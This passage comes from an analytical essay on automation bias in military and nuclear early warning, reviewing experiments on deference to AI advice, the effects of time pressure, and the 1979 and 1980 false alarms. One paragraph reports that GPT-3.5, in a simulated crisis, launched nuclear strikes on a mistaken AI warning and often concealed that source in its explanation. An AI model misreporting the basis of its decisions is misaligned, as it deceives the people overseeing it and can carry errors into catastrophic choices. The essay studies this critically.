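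The volunteers with the computer did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that the computer failed to flag, which psychologists call errors of omission. They also made errors of commission, following its recommendations when the instruments contradicted them. They could have avoided both kinds of error by checking the instruments. At a warning desk, overlooking a real missile that a filter has dropped would be an error of omission, and endorsing a false track because of its score would be an error of commission.

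Later work suggests that people are more likely to defer wrongly to an aid with a steady record. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors of deference with an aid of constant high accuracy than with one whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues infer that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. That inference goes a little beyond the comparison, since constancy may matter as much as accuracy. Users who sometimes see an aid perform poorly have a recurring reminder to check for themselves.

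People who follow a larger share of a machine's mistakes don't necessarily make more mistakes overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reliable aid is wrong once in 1,000 cases and its users follow 60 per cent of its mistakes. They will make 0.6 mistakes per 1,000 cases. If a less reliable aid is wrong once in 50 cases and its users follow only 20 per cent of its mistakes, they will make 4. A hospital should prefer the more reliable aid. The choice is harder for a warning centre, because one error might start a war, and staff using the more reliable aid would be badly prepared for it after so little practice at catching errors.

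### Friend or foe in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn's survey, published in 2024, tested deference on a military task. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it was friendly or hostile by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten real rounds, with seven or ten seconds to answer each and some of the features partly or completely hidden.

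In most rounds, an adviser, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then gave its own identification, and the participant could keep or change the first answer. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested and trained. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of the description.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. There were only two possible answers, so random advice would contradict a participant about half the time. If participants switched only when the adviser disagreed with them, they did so in nearly half of those cases.

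The main result concerns familiarity with AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured by combining each participant's knowledge, experience and general exposure into one index. With AI advice, the predicted chance of switching was 20 per cent for people at the bottom of the index, 25 per cent in the middle and 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. On this account, complete beginners are wary of AI, people with some exposure trust it too much, and experts come closer to the right level of trust.

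Switching is a poor measure of error here because half of the advice was correct. An appendix gives a better measure, covering only changes from wrong to right or right to wrong among participants who had done badly during practice. For those with the least AI background, about 50 per cent of these changes were improvements, so the advice misled them about as often as it helped. The share rose to nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. This supports the idea that knowing more about AI helps people use it well, although people with more background may also have been better at identifying aircraft.

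A more basic problem with calling any of this bias is that participants did little better than chance in the practice rounds, averaging 2.65 correct out of five when guessing would average 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing, and is told that an adviser has been extensively tested, has good reason to follow its advice, which was worthless here only because the researchers had made it so.

In the survey, participants who got every practice round right switched their answers in 18 per cent of rounds with AI advice, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Participants also switched slightly more often in harder rounds. If the same pattern holds in a warning centre, officers should defer most when they are least sure of themselves, as they might well be in a large attack.

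Age made almost no difference. Forty extra years would change the rate of switching by an estimated two percentage points at most. This is some evidence against the guess, made at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop, that national leaders would be slow to trust AI because they tend to be older.

### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets were less likely to follow wrong AI advice, but the paper gives two quite different pairs of figures for how often each group did so.

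The first pair of figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, comes from a count. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 rounds and civilians in 143 of 1,592. These totals appear to include every easier round with AI advice, although the AI was right in about half of them. The second pair, 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, comes from a regression, a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as age and sex. It uses only the rounds in which the AI was wrong. The two results agree, because halving the number of rounds roughly doubles the rate.

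Even the higher figures probably understate how often people deferred to the AI, because participants sometimes began with the same wrong answer as the AI and so had no right answer to abandon. Practice scores allow a rough correction, since cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and civilians 52 per cent.

| Rounds included | Cadets who followed wrong AI advice | Civilians who did |
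|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Only those in which the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Only those in which the AI was wrong and the person was right at first (estimate) | about 10% | about 35% |

The last row is based on the assumption that people were as accurate in the easier rounds as during practice. They were probably somewhat less accurate, because practice had no time limit and showed all the features. Of the rows, it is still the best measure of how often someone with the right answer drops it because a machine disagrees, which is what a commander would want to know.

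The paper's figures for algorithm aversion need more correction. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. But the AI was right in only about half of the rounds. If the percentages are of all rounds, people must have rejected correct advice about nine times out of ten, which is hard to believe.

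The count probably includes people who already had the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. The paper describes selecting rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the totals don't fit that description. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four out of nine rounds, there should be about 524 rounds before any selection, and the paper reports 516. Selecting only contradictions should have left about half as many.

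Practice scores again give a rough idea of the true numbers. If cadets were right at first 77 per cent of the time, about 200 of their 229 supposed rejections were cases of agreement. That leaves about 30 real refusals, or 6 per cent of rounds. The same calculation for civilians leaves about 300, or 19 per cent. These estimates could easily be off by a good deal, but if they are roughly right, aversion was only slightly more common than automation bias among the cadets, and the cadets were better than the civilians at both accepting good advice and resisting bad advice.

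Some of the remaining refusals may not reflect aversion to the machine either. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that a person who keeps an answer may distrust the machine or may just feel confident. Someone who studied the wings for ten seconds and judged the aircraft hostile would probably have resisted advice from any source.

The paper suggests that military education and training with AI may have helped the cadets do better, but accepts that it cannot prove this. Its regression gives the idea little support. Being a West Point cadet made a clear difference, but a person's AI background, trust in AI and practice score did not predict who would follow wrong advice. If knowledge of AI were the main protection, one would expect its effect to appear in the regression, as it seemed to in the earlier survey.

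The cadets had also passed a demanding selection process and attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because the aircraft task had not changed and the average person still knew little about AI. The task was the same, but attitudes could have changed a lot in those three years, which began with the arrival of ChatGPT. By 2025 most students had probably seen a chatbot give a wrong answer in a confident tone. Civilians who agreed that AI is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed led by 6.9 points. Without a civilian group from 2025, nobody can tell how much of that difference comes from surveying West Point cadets and how much from surveying them three years later.

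The cadets did pay attention to how well the adviser had been tested, as one would want from an officer. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The description hardly mattered to the civilians, whose rates were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. (The paper's summary tables give rates about twice as high for both groups, apparently because of a different way of counting rounds.) Paying attention to testing did not help the cadets in this experiment, because the description had no connection with how often the advice was right.

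### A false warning about North Korea

Mistaking a friendly aircraft for a hostile one is very different from starting a nuclear war. An undergraduate thesis by Tao Burga, then a student at Brown University, came closer to the situation that worries Scharre. *Tao Burga*, a staff profile from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), summarises his work.

Burga put 113 people through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each one, participants had a minute and 45 seconds to read 25 early-warning indicators, such as a sudden silence in North Korean communications. They estimated the chance that North Korea was about to launch and decided whether to strike first with nuclear weapons. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

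One group saw only the indicators. The other two also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, though Burga had written it himself. In one of these groups, the assessments matched the outcomes of all four early crises. In the other, one assessment was wrong, giving an unreasonably high risk for a crisis that was plainly not dangerous.

In the fifth crisis, which was the test, the indicators did not look alarming, but the AI gave a 67 per cent chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Of the participants whose AI had always been right, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen the AI fail. A single failure seems to have been enough to cancel the effect, which makes showing people such a failure interesting as a form of training.

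Those percentages fit groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, which would mean 11, 3 and 4 people launched. With numbers that small, the effect of the reliable AI could be from about 5 to 41 percentage points. The direction of the effect is probably right, but the threefold increase is too imprecise an estimate to apply to a real warning centre.

The launches may have been weak or strong automation bias. Participants could see all 25 indicators, but some may have skimmed them and relied on the AI's summary, while others may have read them, found nothing alarming and followed the AI anyway. The AI's assessment used the same 25 indicators, so it contained no new information about North Korea. A participant could still reasonably think that an AI with a perfect record was better at interpreting them. Launching on that basis is much harder to defend, because the AI's own estimate left a one-in-three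 chance that North Korea was not about to attack.

The choice of 67 per cent may also have mattered. Across all five crises, participants tended to launch once they put the chance of attack above roughly 61 per cent, and anyone who took the AI's number at face value was just over that threshold. A warning of 55 per cent might have led to far fewer launches, even from people who trusted the AI just as much.

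Burga ran the same exercise with two language models in place of people, ten times for each model in each group. Without AI advice, neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from the AI that had always been right, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 explained its decision without mentioning the AI's warning and described the indicators themselves as high-risk. Both models are very old, and the result doesn't establish anything about current ones. But it illustrates how a second program could repeat the first one's mistake without mentioning its source.

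### What officers say and what soldiers approve

Cadets and students are very different from the people who would brief a president. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed a more comparable group, senior officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Most were between 36 and 55, and the American military will choose future generals and admirals from among them.

Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge imaginary cases with several features varied at random, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature affects their answers. Each officer read nine scenarios in which the US Army used a new AI technology in a large war. Nine features varied, including what the AI was for, how precise it was, who regulated it, how much control people kept and how many civilians died. For each scenario, the officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted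 to run from 0 to 1.

The service members' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise AI and 0.59 for the least precise. They also trusted AI more when it was not fully autonomous and when international rules governed it. Lushenko takes this as evidence against earlier claims that service members defer to machines uncritically. *Trust but verify* (2024) says that service members in general question the merits of teaming up with AI.

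Such results are reassuring about what officers believe they should consider, but they don't show how the same officers would respond to an alarm, because stated trust and behaviour can differ. A person may sincerely prefer precise, well-regulated AI and still accept an unchecked finding at three in the morning. The scenarios also describe AI-enabled technology in the field, although Lushenko is interested in decisions by senior leaders.

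In his results, the officers trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for carrying out strikes, with an average of 0.68. This preference is natural, since intelligence work does not kill anyone directly. But Shanahan expects machine findings to reach nuclear decisions unnoticed through intelligence work, so officers may be least suspicious of AI where its errors are hardest to see.

The largest study of military personnel found the opposite of automation bias. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of a real system that recommends military targets, and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary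 Battlefields*, 2026). The gap was widest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. In their abstract, Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky call the results strong evidence of algorithmic aversion (reproduced in Schneier on Security, *AI for Military Support*, 2026).

This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically prefer machines, and it suggests that higher stakes make them more wary. Shereshevsky stresses that it is a single study with clear limitations. The study also compares only two sources, so people who approve fewer strikes based on information from a machine than from an officer may still approve too many in both cases. And if the officers' information was more reliable than the software's, preferring it would be sensible rather than a sign of aversion to machines.

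Shandler and colleagues report that extra detail led to more thoughtful evaluation, but it could also have made the software's recommendations more persuasive whether or not they were right.

Reluctance to believe machines is a safeguard against acting on a false missile alarm, but it becomes dangerous when the machine is right and the officer is wrong. An officer convinced that an attack has begun, for example, might dismiss software that correctly traces the alarm to a faulty detector.

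### Deference to machines or to advice

In most of these studies people respond to advice, but not clearly to machines in particular. Cadets switched in 6.5 per cent of rounds with AI advice and 6.1 per cent with human advice, while civilians switched in 12.1 and 11.1 per cent. Neither difference is statistically significant. In the full survey of 9,000 people, a well-tested human analyst persuaded slightly more people than a well-tested AI, but an AI still in testing persuaded more than a human still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may regard even an unfinished algorithm as less prone to error than a novice.

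Burga's experiment had no group with a human adviser, so it cannot separate the two explanations. If a respected analyst had been right about four crises and then recommended a strike, perhaps just as many people would have launched. Burga accepts this and says "automation bias" may then be the wrong name for what he found.

The errors of omission in Skitka and colleagues' flight experiment are harder to explain as ordinary advice-taking, because the volunteers who missed events had received no advice about them. They had stopped watching because an automated system was monitoring events for them. A human lookout might have the same effect, but people rarely have a colleague who never tires or complains and is almost always right. Kahn and colleagues note that their design could not measure omission, and neither Burga's test nor the targeting study examined it. The recent experiments most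 relevant to military decisions have therefore not tested errors of omission, which matter most for a filter that hides false tracks.

If people defer to machines mostly as they would to a human adviser, officers in a warning centre without software would still follow a mistaken analyst. This somewhat weakens the case for keeping software out. But a machine's mistake can do more damage than an analyst's, even if people trust both equally, because several desks may rely on the same software and it is harder to question.

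People sometimes defer to a machine because they have been ordered to. Press reports described Israeli operators approving targets from an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds, which many commentators took as automation bias. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports were probably wrong, and that the approvals reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. If officers are under standing orders to treat any score above 0.9 as a missile, an officer who does so is not making a psychological mistake. Any mistake was made by whoever wrote the orders, and testing individual officers would not reveal it.

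### From volunteers to a president

None of the experiments reproduces a real nuclear warning, and the differences could bias the results in either direction. Burga's participants had an average age of 27, and 68 per cent reported no relevant expertise. Nearly one in eleven of those without AI chose to start a nuclear war over indicators that did not look alarming, which suggests some took the exercise less seriously than a president would. People who know millions of lives are at stake may check more carefully, and leaders may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons.

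Burga also lists reasons why deference might be greater in reality. His participants had four good experiences with the AI, while an officer might have years of them. Participants could read all the evidence the AI used, but a real system might combine thousands of indicators that no person could review. An officer would also be under more stress and have a heavier workload. Burga doesn't claim to know which set of reasons is stronger, and the evidence doesn't settle it. AI systems have improved greatly since his experiment and the surveys of 2022 to 2025, and people who have seen software solve problems that they can't may now be more willing to trust it.

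How readily people defer to a machine finding may depend on their place in the chain of command. Like the volunteers in the flight experiment, a sensor operator who handles thousands of tracks a month has a dull task and an aid that is nearly always right, so errors of omission seem a real danger. A president may never have used the software, and so may have no habit of relying on it and no experience of its mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that people with so little background would be slightly wary of a finding labeled "AI".

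The president would probably not see a label identifying the finding as a machine's. By minute 9 of Blair's schedule, the STRATCOM commander is presenting what the operator saw on screen, in person and as a confidence rating. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, the most persuasive adviser was a thoroughly trained human. Even participants with perfect practice scores, who were harder to sway with AI advice, changed their answers for that adviser about 24 per cent of the time. A president who would hesitate to trust a machine might accept the same finding from a four-star officer, without knowing that the officer, or someone earlier in the reporting chain, had deferred to a machine.

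## What time pressure does to human checking

Everyone in Tao Burga's imaginary nuclear crises had a minute and 45 seconds to decide, so his results can't show whether fewer people would have followed the AI's mistaken warning if they had had more time. Several researchers have varied the time allowed, but nearly always in tasks unrelated to nuclear weapons. Their results conflict, partly because it seems to matter whether people see the machine's answer before or after forming their own view.

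### What a deadline does to judgement

People in a hurry examine less evidence. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reviews research showing that the stress of a deadline narrows attention and reduces working memory, the ability to hold several facts in mind at once. A hurried officer with a classifier's score, the raw infrared frames and data from a second satellite might look properly at only one of them, most likely whichever is already on the screen. Amoroso and colleagues, drawing on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, add that people build the best story they can from what is in front of them and neglect what is missing. An officer who sees a track on a display could easily overlook the lack of a matching track from the second satellite.

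Hurried people also stop revising their estimates too soon. In what psychologists call anchoring, people start from the first figure they see and adjust away from it, usually not far enough. Adjusting takes effort, and a deadline can interrupt it. If an officer sees a score of 0.93 and then notices that the plume has an odd shape, the officer's own estimate may still be close to 0.93 when time runs out.

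*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2020) expresses anchoring as a distortion of Bayes' rule. An anchored person in effect raises the likelihood ratio of the machine's finding to a power, β, greater than 1, before multiplying the earlier odds by the result. For the invented sensor with a likelihood ratio of 9,900, a β of 1.2 would raise the apparent chance of attack after a calm-hour alarm from 9 to 38 per cent. Nobody has measured β for warning officers, and 1.2 is only an illustration, but it shows that giving slightly too much weight to strong evidence can change the conclusion a great deal.

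Fear and workload may have effects similar to those of time pressure. McGuire and Bernkopf write in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) that high stress can shift people from deliberate to intuitive decisions about whether to rely on a machine, and that competing tasks leave them less capacity to think about it. A real missile warning would combine fear, competing tasks and a deadline, whereas most experiments change only the deadline.

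### Experiments that shorten the clock

In 2009 Rice and Keller reported an experiment in which time pressure improved people's performance. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013), people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. People under time pressure tended to comply with it and did as well as the aid or better. Tunstall and Rice found that the benefit of time pressure was greater for hard-to-find targets.

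Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, had people search for targets in a simulated drone mission with automated aids of varying reliability. Time pressure made people depend on the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

Later experiments give a better idea of the size of the effect. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a class, using ten facts about each student and an AI's prediction. Rastogi and colleagues told them the AI was 85 per cent accurate, then reversed its prediction in eight fairly clear cases so that trained participants had reason to disagree.

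Swaroop and colleagues asked people to prescribe medicines for imaginary sick aliens using a set of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 per cent of the time, and a wrong one the rest of the time. Some participants saw a 60-second timer that turned red at zero, but they could keep working after that. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between working with and without the timer. They kept up much the same pace after the timer disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. In the second, each of 316 new participants worked either with the timer throughout or without it.

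Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

| Experiment | When people saw the advice | Time allowed | Measure | More time | Less time |
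|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deciding Fast and Slow* | With the case | 25 or 10 seconds | Accepted wrong advice | 33% | 52% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, first experiment | With the puzzle | No timer or 60 seconds | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or inferior | 51% | 56% |
| The same, second experiment | With the puzzle | No timer or 60 seconds | The same | 41% | 59% |
| The same, second experiment | After giving their own answer | No timer or 60 seconds | The same | 36% | 44% |
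| Rosbach and colleagues | With the image | No limit or 10 seconds | Dropped a correct judgement for wrong advice | 7% | 7% |
| The same | With the image | No limit or 10 seconds | Weight given to the AI's estimate, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

All but one of the measures rise under time pressure, though the sizes of the increases are uncertain. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, each participant saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit, and the effect of having 15 fewer seconds could be anywhere from about 2 to 27 percentage points. The increase in Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment could easily be due to chance. They call the increase marginal for people who answered before seeing the advice.

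The two results from Rosbach and colleagues may not conflict. The researchers counted a judgement as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, a threshold that matters for a genetic test, so a hurried expert could move closer to the AI's estimate without crossing it. The first rating of a missile warning also has a threshold, above which officers call the president. A small shift towards a classifier's score would matter most if an officer's own rating was already close to that threshold.

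The experts also gave little sign of having relied on the AI more. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that their average confidence was 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it. If warning officers are similar, asking them how sure they were wouldn't tell a commander whether haste had affected their judgement.

The evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on AI advice is not robust, although *Offloading Score* (2026) describes it that way for tools. Rosbach and colleagues call earlier findings mixed, and cite an experiment by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied on automation less when time was critical. People may also use a machine more without thinking less. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, reports an experiment in which planners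 matched missiles to missions. Under time pressure, they used the software more often but did not significantly change how they solved the problem.

### Time to form a view and time to revise it

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) offer a possible reason for the conflict. Their participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. According to Swaroop and colleagues' summary, cutting the time before the first answer did not consistently make people rely on the AI more, but they usually relied on it less when they had less time to reconsider.

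People under time pressure may keep whichever answer came first, whether it was their own or the machine's. This would explain why the timer in Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment raised acceptance of bad advice by 18 percentage points when people saw the advice immediately, but by only 8 when they had already answered. This explanation is a guess that combines results from quite different tasks. If it is right, time pressure would also make people less likely to correct their own mistakes. For example, an officer who had wrongly decided that an attack was real would be less likely to reconsider with only ten seconds to read the software's report of a faulty detector.

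Extra time seems to help little once people have seen the machine's answer. In the second experiment in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, 479 participants had three useful facts about each student that the AI lacked, much as an officer may know things about the world that a classifier doesn't. When the AI was both unsure and wrong, people given 25 seconds were right 61.8 per cent of the time without its prediction and 37.5 per cent of the time with it. The second figure was only about one point higher than for people who saw the prediction and had 17.5 seconds. When people with 25 seconds were also told that the AI's confidence was low, they were right 43.8 per cent of the time.

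Those tasks took seconds. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, used a longer task, closer to reading an intelligence briefing. They asked 393 people to act as city councillors, read seven documents of varying trustworthiness about polluted water, and write an essay defending a decision on a company's offer to deal with it. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes, with access to a chatbot that had been given the documents for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

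With ten minutes, people who had the chatbot at the start wrote the best essays. They averaged 3.80 points on a scale that rewards valid arguments and use of sources, compared with 2.75 for people who never had it. With 30 minutes, the pattern tended to reverse, and people who began on their own did better. The extra 20 minutes improved their essays a good deal, but helped people who started with the chatbot only modestly. Those who started with the chatbot also remembered less of the documents. The groups rated their own thinking about the same.

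The chatbot in this experiment was accurate as far as Zhi and colleagues could tell, so the results concern good summaries. They still bear on the argument that machine analysis gives leaders more time. An extra 20 minutes may improve a president's judgement less if he or she starts with a machine-drafted summary instead of the original reports. If the president has only ten minutes in total, starting with the summary may be better.

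### When deferring in a hurry makes sense

Relying more on a machine when time is short can be reasonable. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, participants without AI scored an average of 0.66 out of 1 with no timer and 0.51 with one. Those who saw the AI's advice immediately scored 0.77 without the timer and 0.74 with it. The timer made them accept more bad advice, but their average score fell by only 0.03, compared with 0.15 for people who had no AI. Copying the AI every time would have scored about 0.70, well above the average for people working alone under the timer.

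The pathology results are similar. With the AI and a ten-second limit, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 12.2 percentage points, slightly better than the 13.6 they managed alone with no limit, though it may have helped that they had already seen the images once. Trusting the AI more when hurried was probably a reasonable tradeoff for them.

In these experiments, the AI was equally accurate with and without a timer. But a nuclear crisis shortens the time available to a warning centre, and may also bring the unfamiliar data on which a classifier does worst. Officers could correctly learn from peacetime exercises that trusting the software saves time, but that lesson might not hold in a crisis. Average accuracy is also a poor guide where one kind of error could start a war, because it weights false alarms and missed targets equally.

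### How far the experiments resemble a nuclear decision

These tasks resemble a sensor operator's job more than a president's. The operator classifies one track after another, often with a machine's label beside it, and has a few minutes at most. A president would make a single decision with advisers on the line, and would have about seven minutes by Blair's estimate. Only the essay task allowed that much time, and its participants worked alone on a fictional dispute about water.

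Participants in the student and alien experiments earned a few dollars, with small bonuses for accuracy. Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge that a puzzle with nothing at stake differs from work in an emergency room, and it differs even more from nuclear warning. People who believe that missiles are coming might check far more carefully, or fear might make them worse at checking. No experiment described here can show which effect would be stronger.

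The results may be too reassuring about operators because the AI made frequent mistakes. In the first experiment in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, only 58 per cent of the AI's predictions in the test were right, so participants had many chances to notice its errors. An operator using a good classifier might go for months without noticing one.

Participants in the alien-treatment game kept working quickly after the timer disappeared, and warning crews might do the same. Crews practise against a clock because an actual attack would leave them very little time. That habit may lead them to rush their checks even in a slow crisis that allows hours. This is a lot to infer from a game, but a military could test it by giving crews an exercise with no deadline straight after one with a strict deadline.

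### Whether faster analysis gives leaders more time

Sarah Mineiro's argument, that every minute saved on analysis is a minute gained for judgement, depends on what happens to the minute. The sum looks like this:

extra time to deliberate = time saved on analysis − new checks − extra options to explain − delay in raising the alarm − time lost to a faster adversary

On Blair's schedule, warning teams have three minutes between the first satellite detection and their first rating, so instant analysis of the satellite data could save at most those three minutes. Notifying the president and getting advisers on the line takes up to five minutes. Breaking Defense describes staff officers in operations centres still typing in information by hand or passing it on over secure phones. Better telephones and data links might therefore save as much time as a better classifier, without giving anyone an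 opaque finding to check.

Suppose that software saves the full three minutes. New checks that cannot overlap with the phone calls take one of them. The software also generates two more options for the president, and explaining these takes another. If officers then wait an extra minute before raising the alarm, because they expect the software to produce a clearer score by then, no time is left. And if the adversary reacts to the faster warning by relying on missiles that arrive two minutes sooner, the president has two minutes less than before. These numbers are invented, but a government could measure the time saved and the three delays in exercises. The adversary's reaction, a danger that McDonnell and colleagues warn of, depends on another government's decisions.

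It also matters when the president gains the extra minutes. Faster analysis of satellite data does not speed up the arrival of radar evidence, so if the president starts deliberating at minute 7 instead of minute 10, all three extra minutes come before radar can confirm the attack. The president could use them to ask questions or contact another government, but might also settle on an answer before the best evidence arrives. The experiments on anchoring suggest that a hurried person may not revise that answer enough. Three minutes saved in sending the launch order would instead come at the end of the deliberation, when radar data are more likely to be available.

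Machine analysis doesn't always speed up decisions. In a 2024 wargame about Taiwan, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, players delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. Careful leaders should do this, but it uses up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

### Where the saved time went in conventional targeting

The clearest public evidence on how a military used such time comes from Gaza, and it is discouraging. Amoroso and colleagues cite press investigations in which Israeli sources said automation had raised output from 50 potential targets a year to 100 a day. Over a full year, that rate would produce about 730 times as many targets, and checking each one as thoroughly as before would take about 730 times as many hours. But one source compared the work to a factory, with no time to examine a target in depth, and said superiors judged staff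 by how many targets they generated.

Amoroso and colleagues call this an induced shortage of time. Commanders created the deadline by expecting people to keep up with the machine, whereas nobody can change the deadline imposed by a missile's flight. If the accounts are accurate, the army used the software's speed to produce more targets and spent little of the saved time on checking.

The accounts come from anonymous sources, though, and Kahn and colleagues doubt some of the early reporting about Lavender. The comparison may also be between quieter years and wartime, when any army would want more targets. Warning officers, unlike targeting staff, do not decide how many missiles to look for.

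The Space Force's filter could instead give operators more time to check. If it removed 80 per cent of the tracks, the same operators could spend five times as long on each of the rest. They would lose that time if commanders reduced the number of operators or if new satellites sent down more false tracks. The time operators have to check therefore depends largely on decisions about staffing and workload.

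### The case for earlier warning

The best argument that AI can lengthen the decision window concerns the period before anyone launches. Chatham House suggests that AI in early warning and intelligence could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate. If software noticed unusual activity at a missile base a day before analysts would, a government would gain hours rather than minutes. Analysts could read the original reports before looking at the software's assessment, and diplomats could ask the other side what it was doing. An extra hour of checking would use little of the time gained.

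Signs that an adversary is preparing to attack are usually ambiguous, and a day's warning gives leaders little extra time if they rightly doubt it. If they believe it, they might use the day to put their own forces on alert, which the adversary could mistake for preparations to attack. An adversary that expects software to detect its preparations a day in advance may also keep its missiles ready to fire at all times, which would leave no preparations to detect.

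## Real alarms and mistakes, and how they were caught or missed

Unlike the volunteers in those experiments, a few officers have had reason to believe that missiles were on their way. American warning computers falsely reported attacks in 1979 and 1980, and Soviet ones did so in 1983. None of those computers used machine learning. In two conventional cases, the destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988 and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, crews had as little time and nobody stopped the mistake. AI tools played some part in two American mistakes in 2026, but the evidence is much thinner because the Pentagon has not published an inquiry into either.

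### Test data on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which then controlled American bombers and ICBMs, showed a large Soviet missile attack. The missiles came from a test scenario. In most accounts, including Lin's, someone had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?*, the General Accounting Office (1981), Congress's audit agency, described the cause more loosely as test data that got into the live warning system.

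Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites, and none of them had detected an attack. The check took about six minutes. By then fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without the president. On Blair's schedule, a check that long would finish after the first confidence rating at minute 4, but well before the president had to decide.

Several command centres had displayed the same attack, but their agreement added no evidence that it was real, because they all received their data from NORAD's computers. The sensor sites could provide independent evidence because the false data had entered the system after them. If the fault had been in software at a satellite ground station, a call to that station might have confirmed the false alarm.

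Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive show some of the reaction. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter about the danger. NORAD later built a separate site for testing software.

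### A faulty chip, 1980

At about 2:30 a.m. on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's displays showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more seconds later. Bomber crews started their engines. The display cleared, then showed ICBMs. The Pentagon's displays also showed missiles, but they didn't match the ones Strategic Air Command was seeing at the same time. NORAD, which was supposed to supply all this information, had no sign of an attack.

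Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the alarm for the Senate Armed Services Committee and published *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). They and the General Accounting Office traced it to a cheap chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's data to the other command centres. To show that the lines were working, this equipment continually sent messages formatted like attack reports, with zeros in place of the missile count. The failing chip sometimes replaced a zero with a two. The design lacked an adequate error check, so the receiving computers displayed whatever number arrived.

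The officers had good reason not to believe the warning, because NORAD's sensors showed nothing. The numbers also grew and vanished at random and differed between Nebraska and Washington, which would not happen in a real attack. Engineers could not find the fault at first, so they kept the same equipment running in the hope that it would recur. It did on 6 June, and bomber crews started their engines again.

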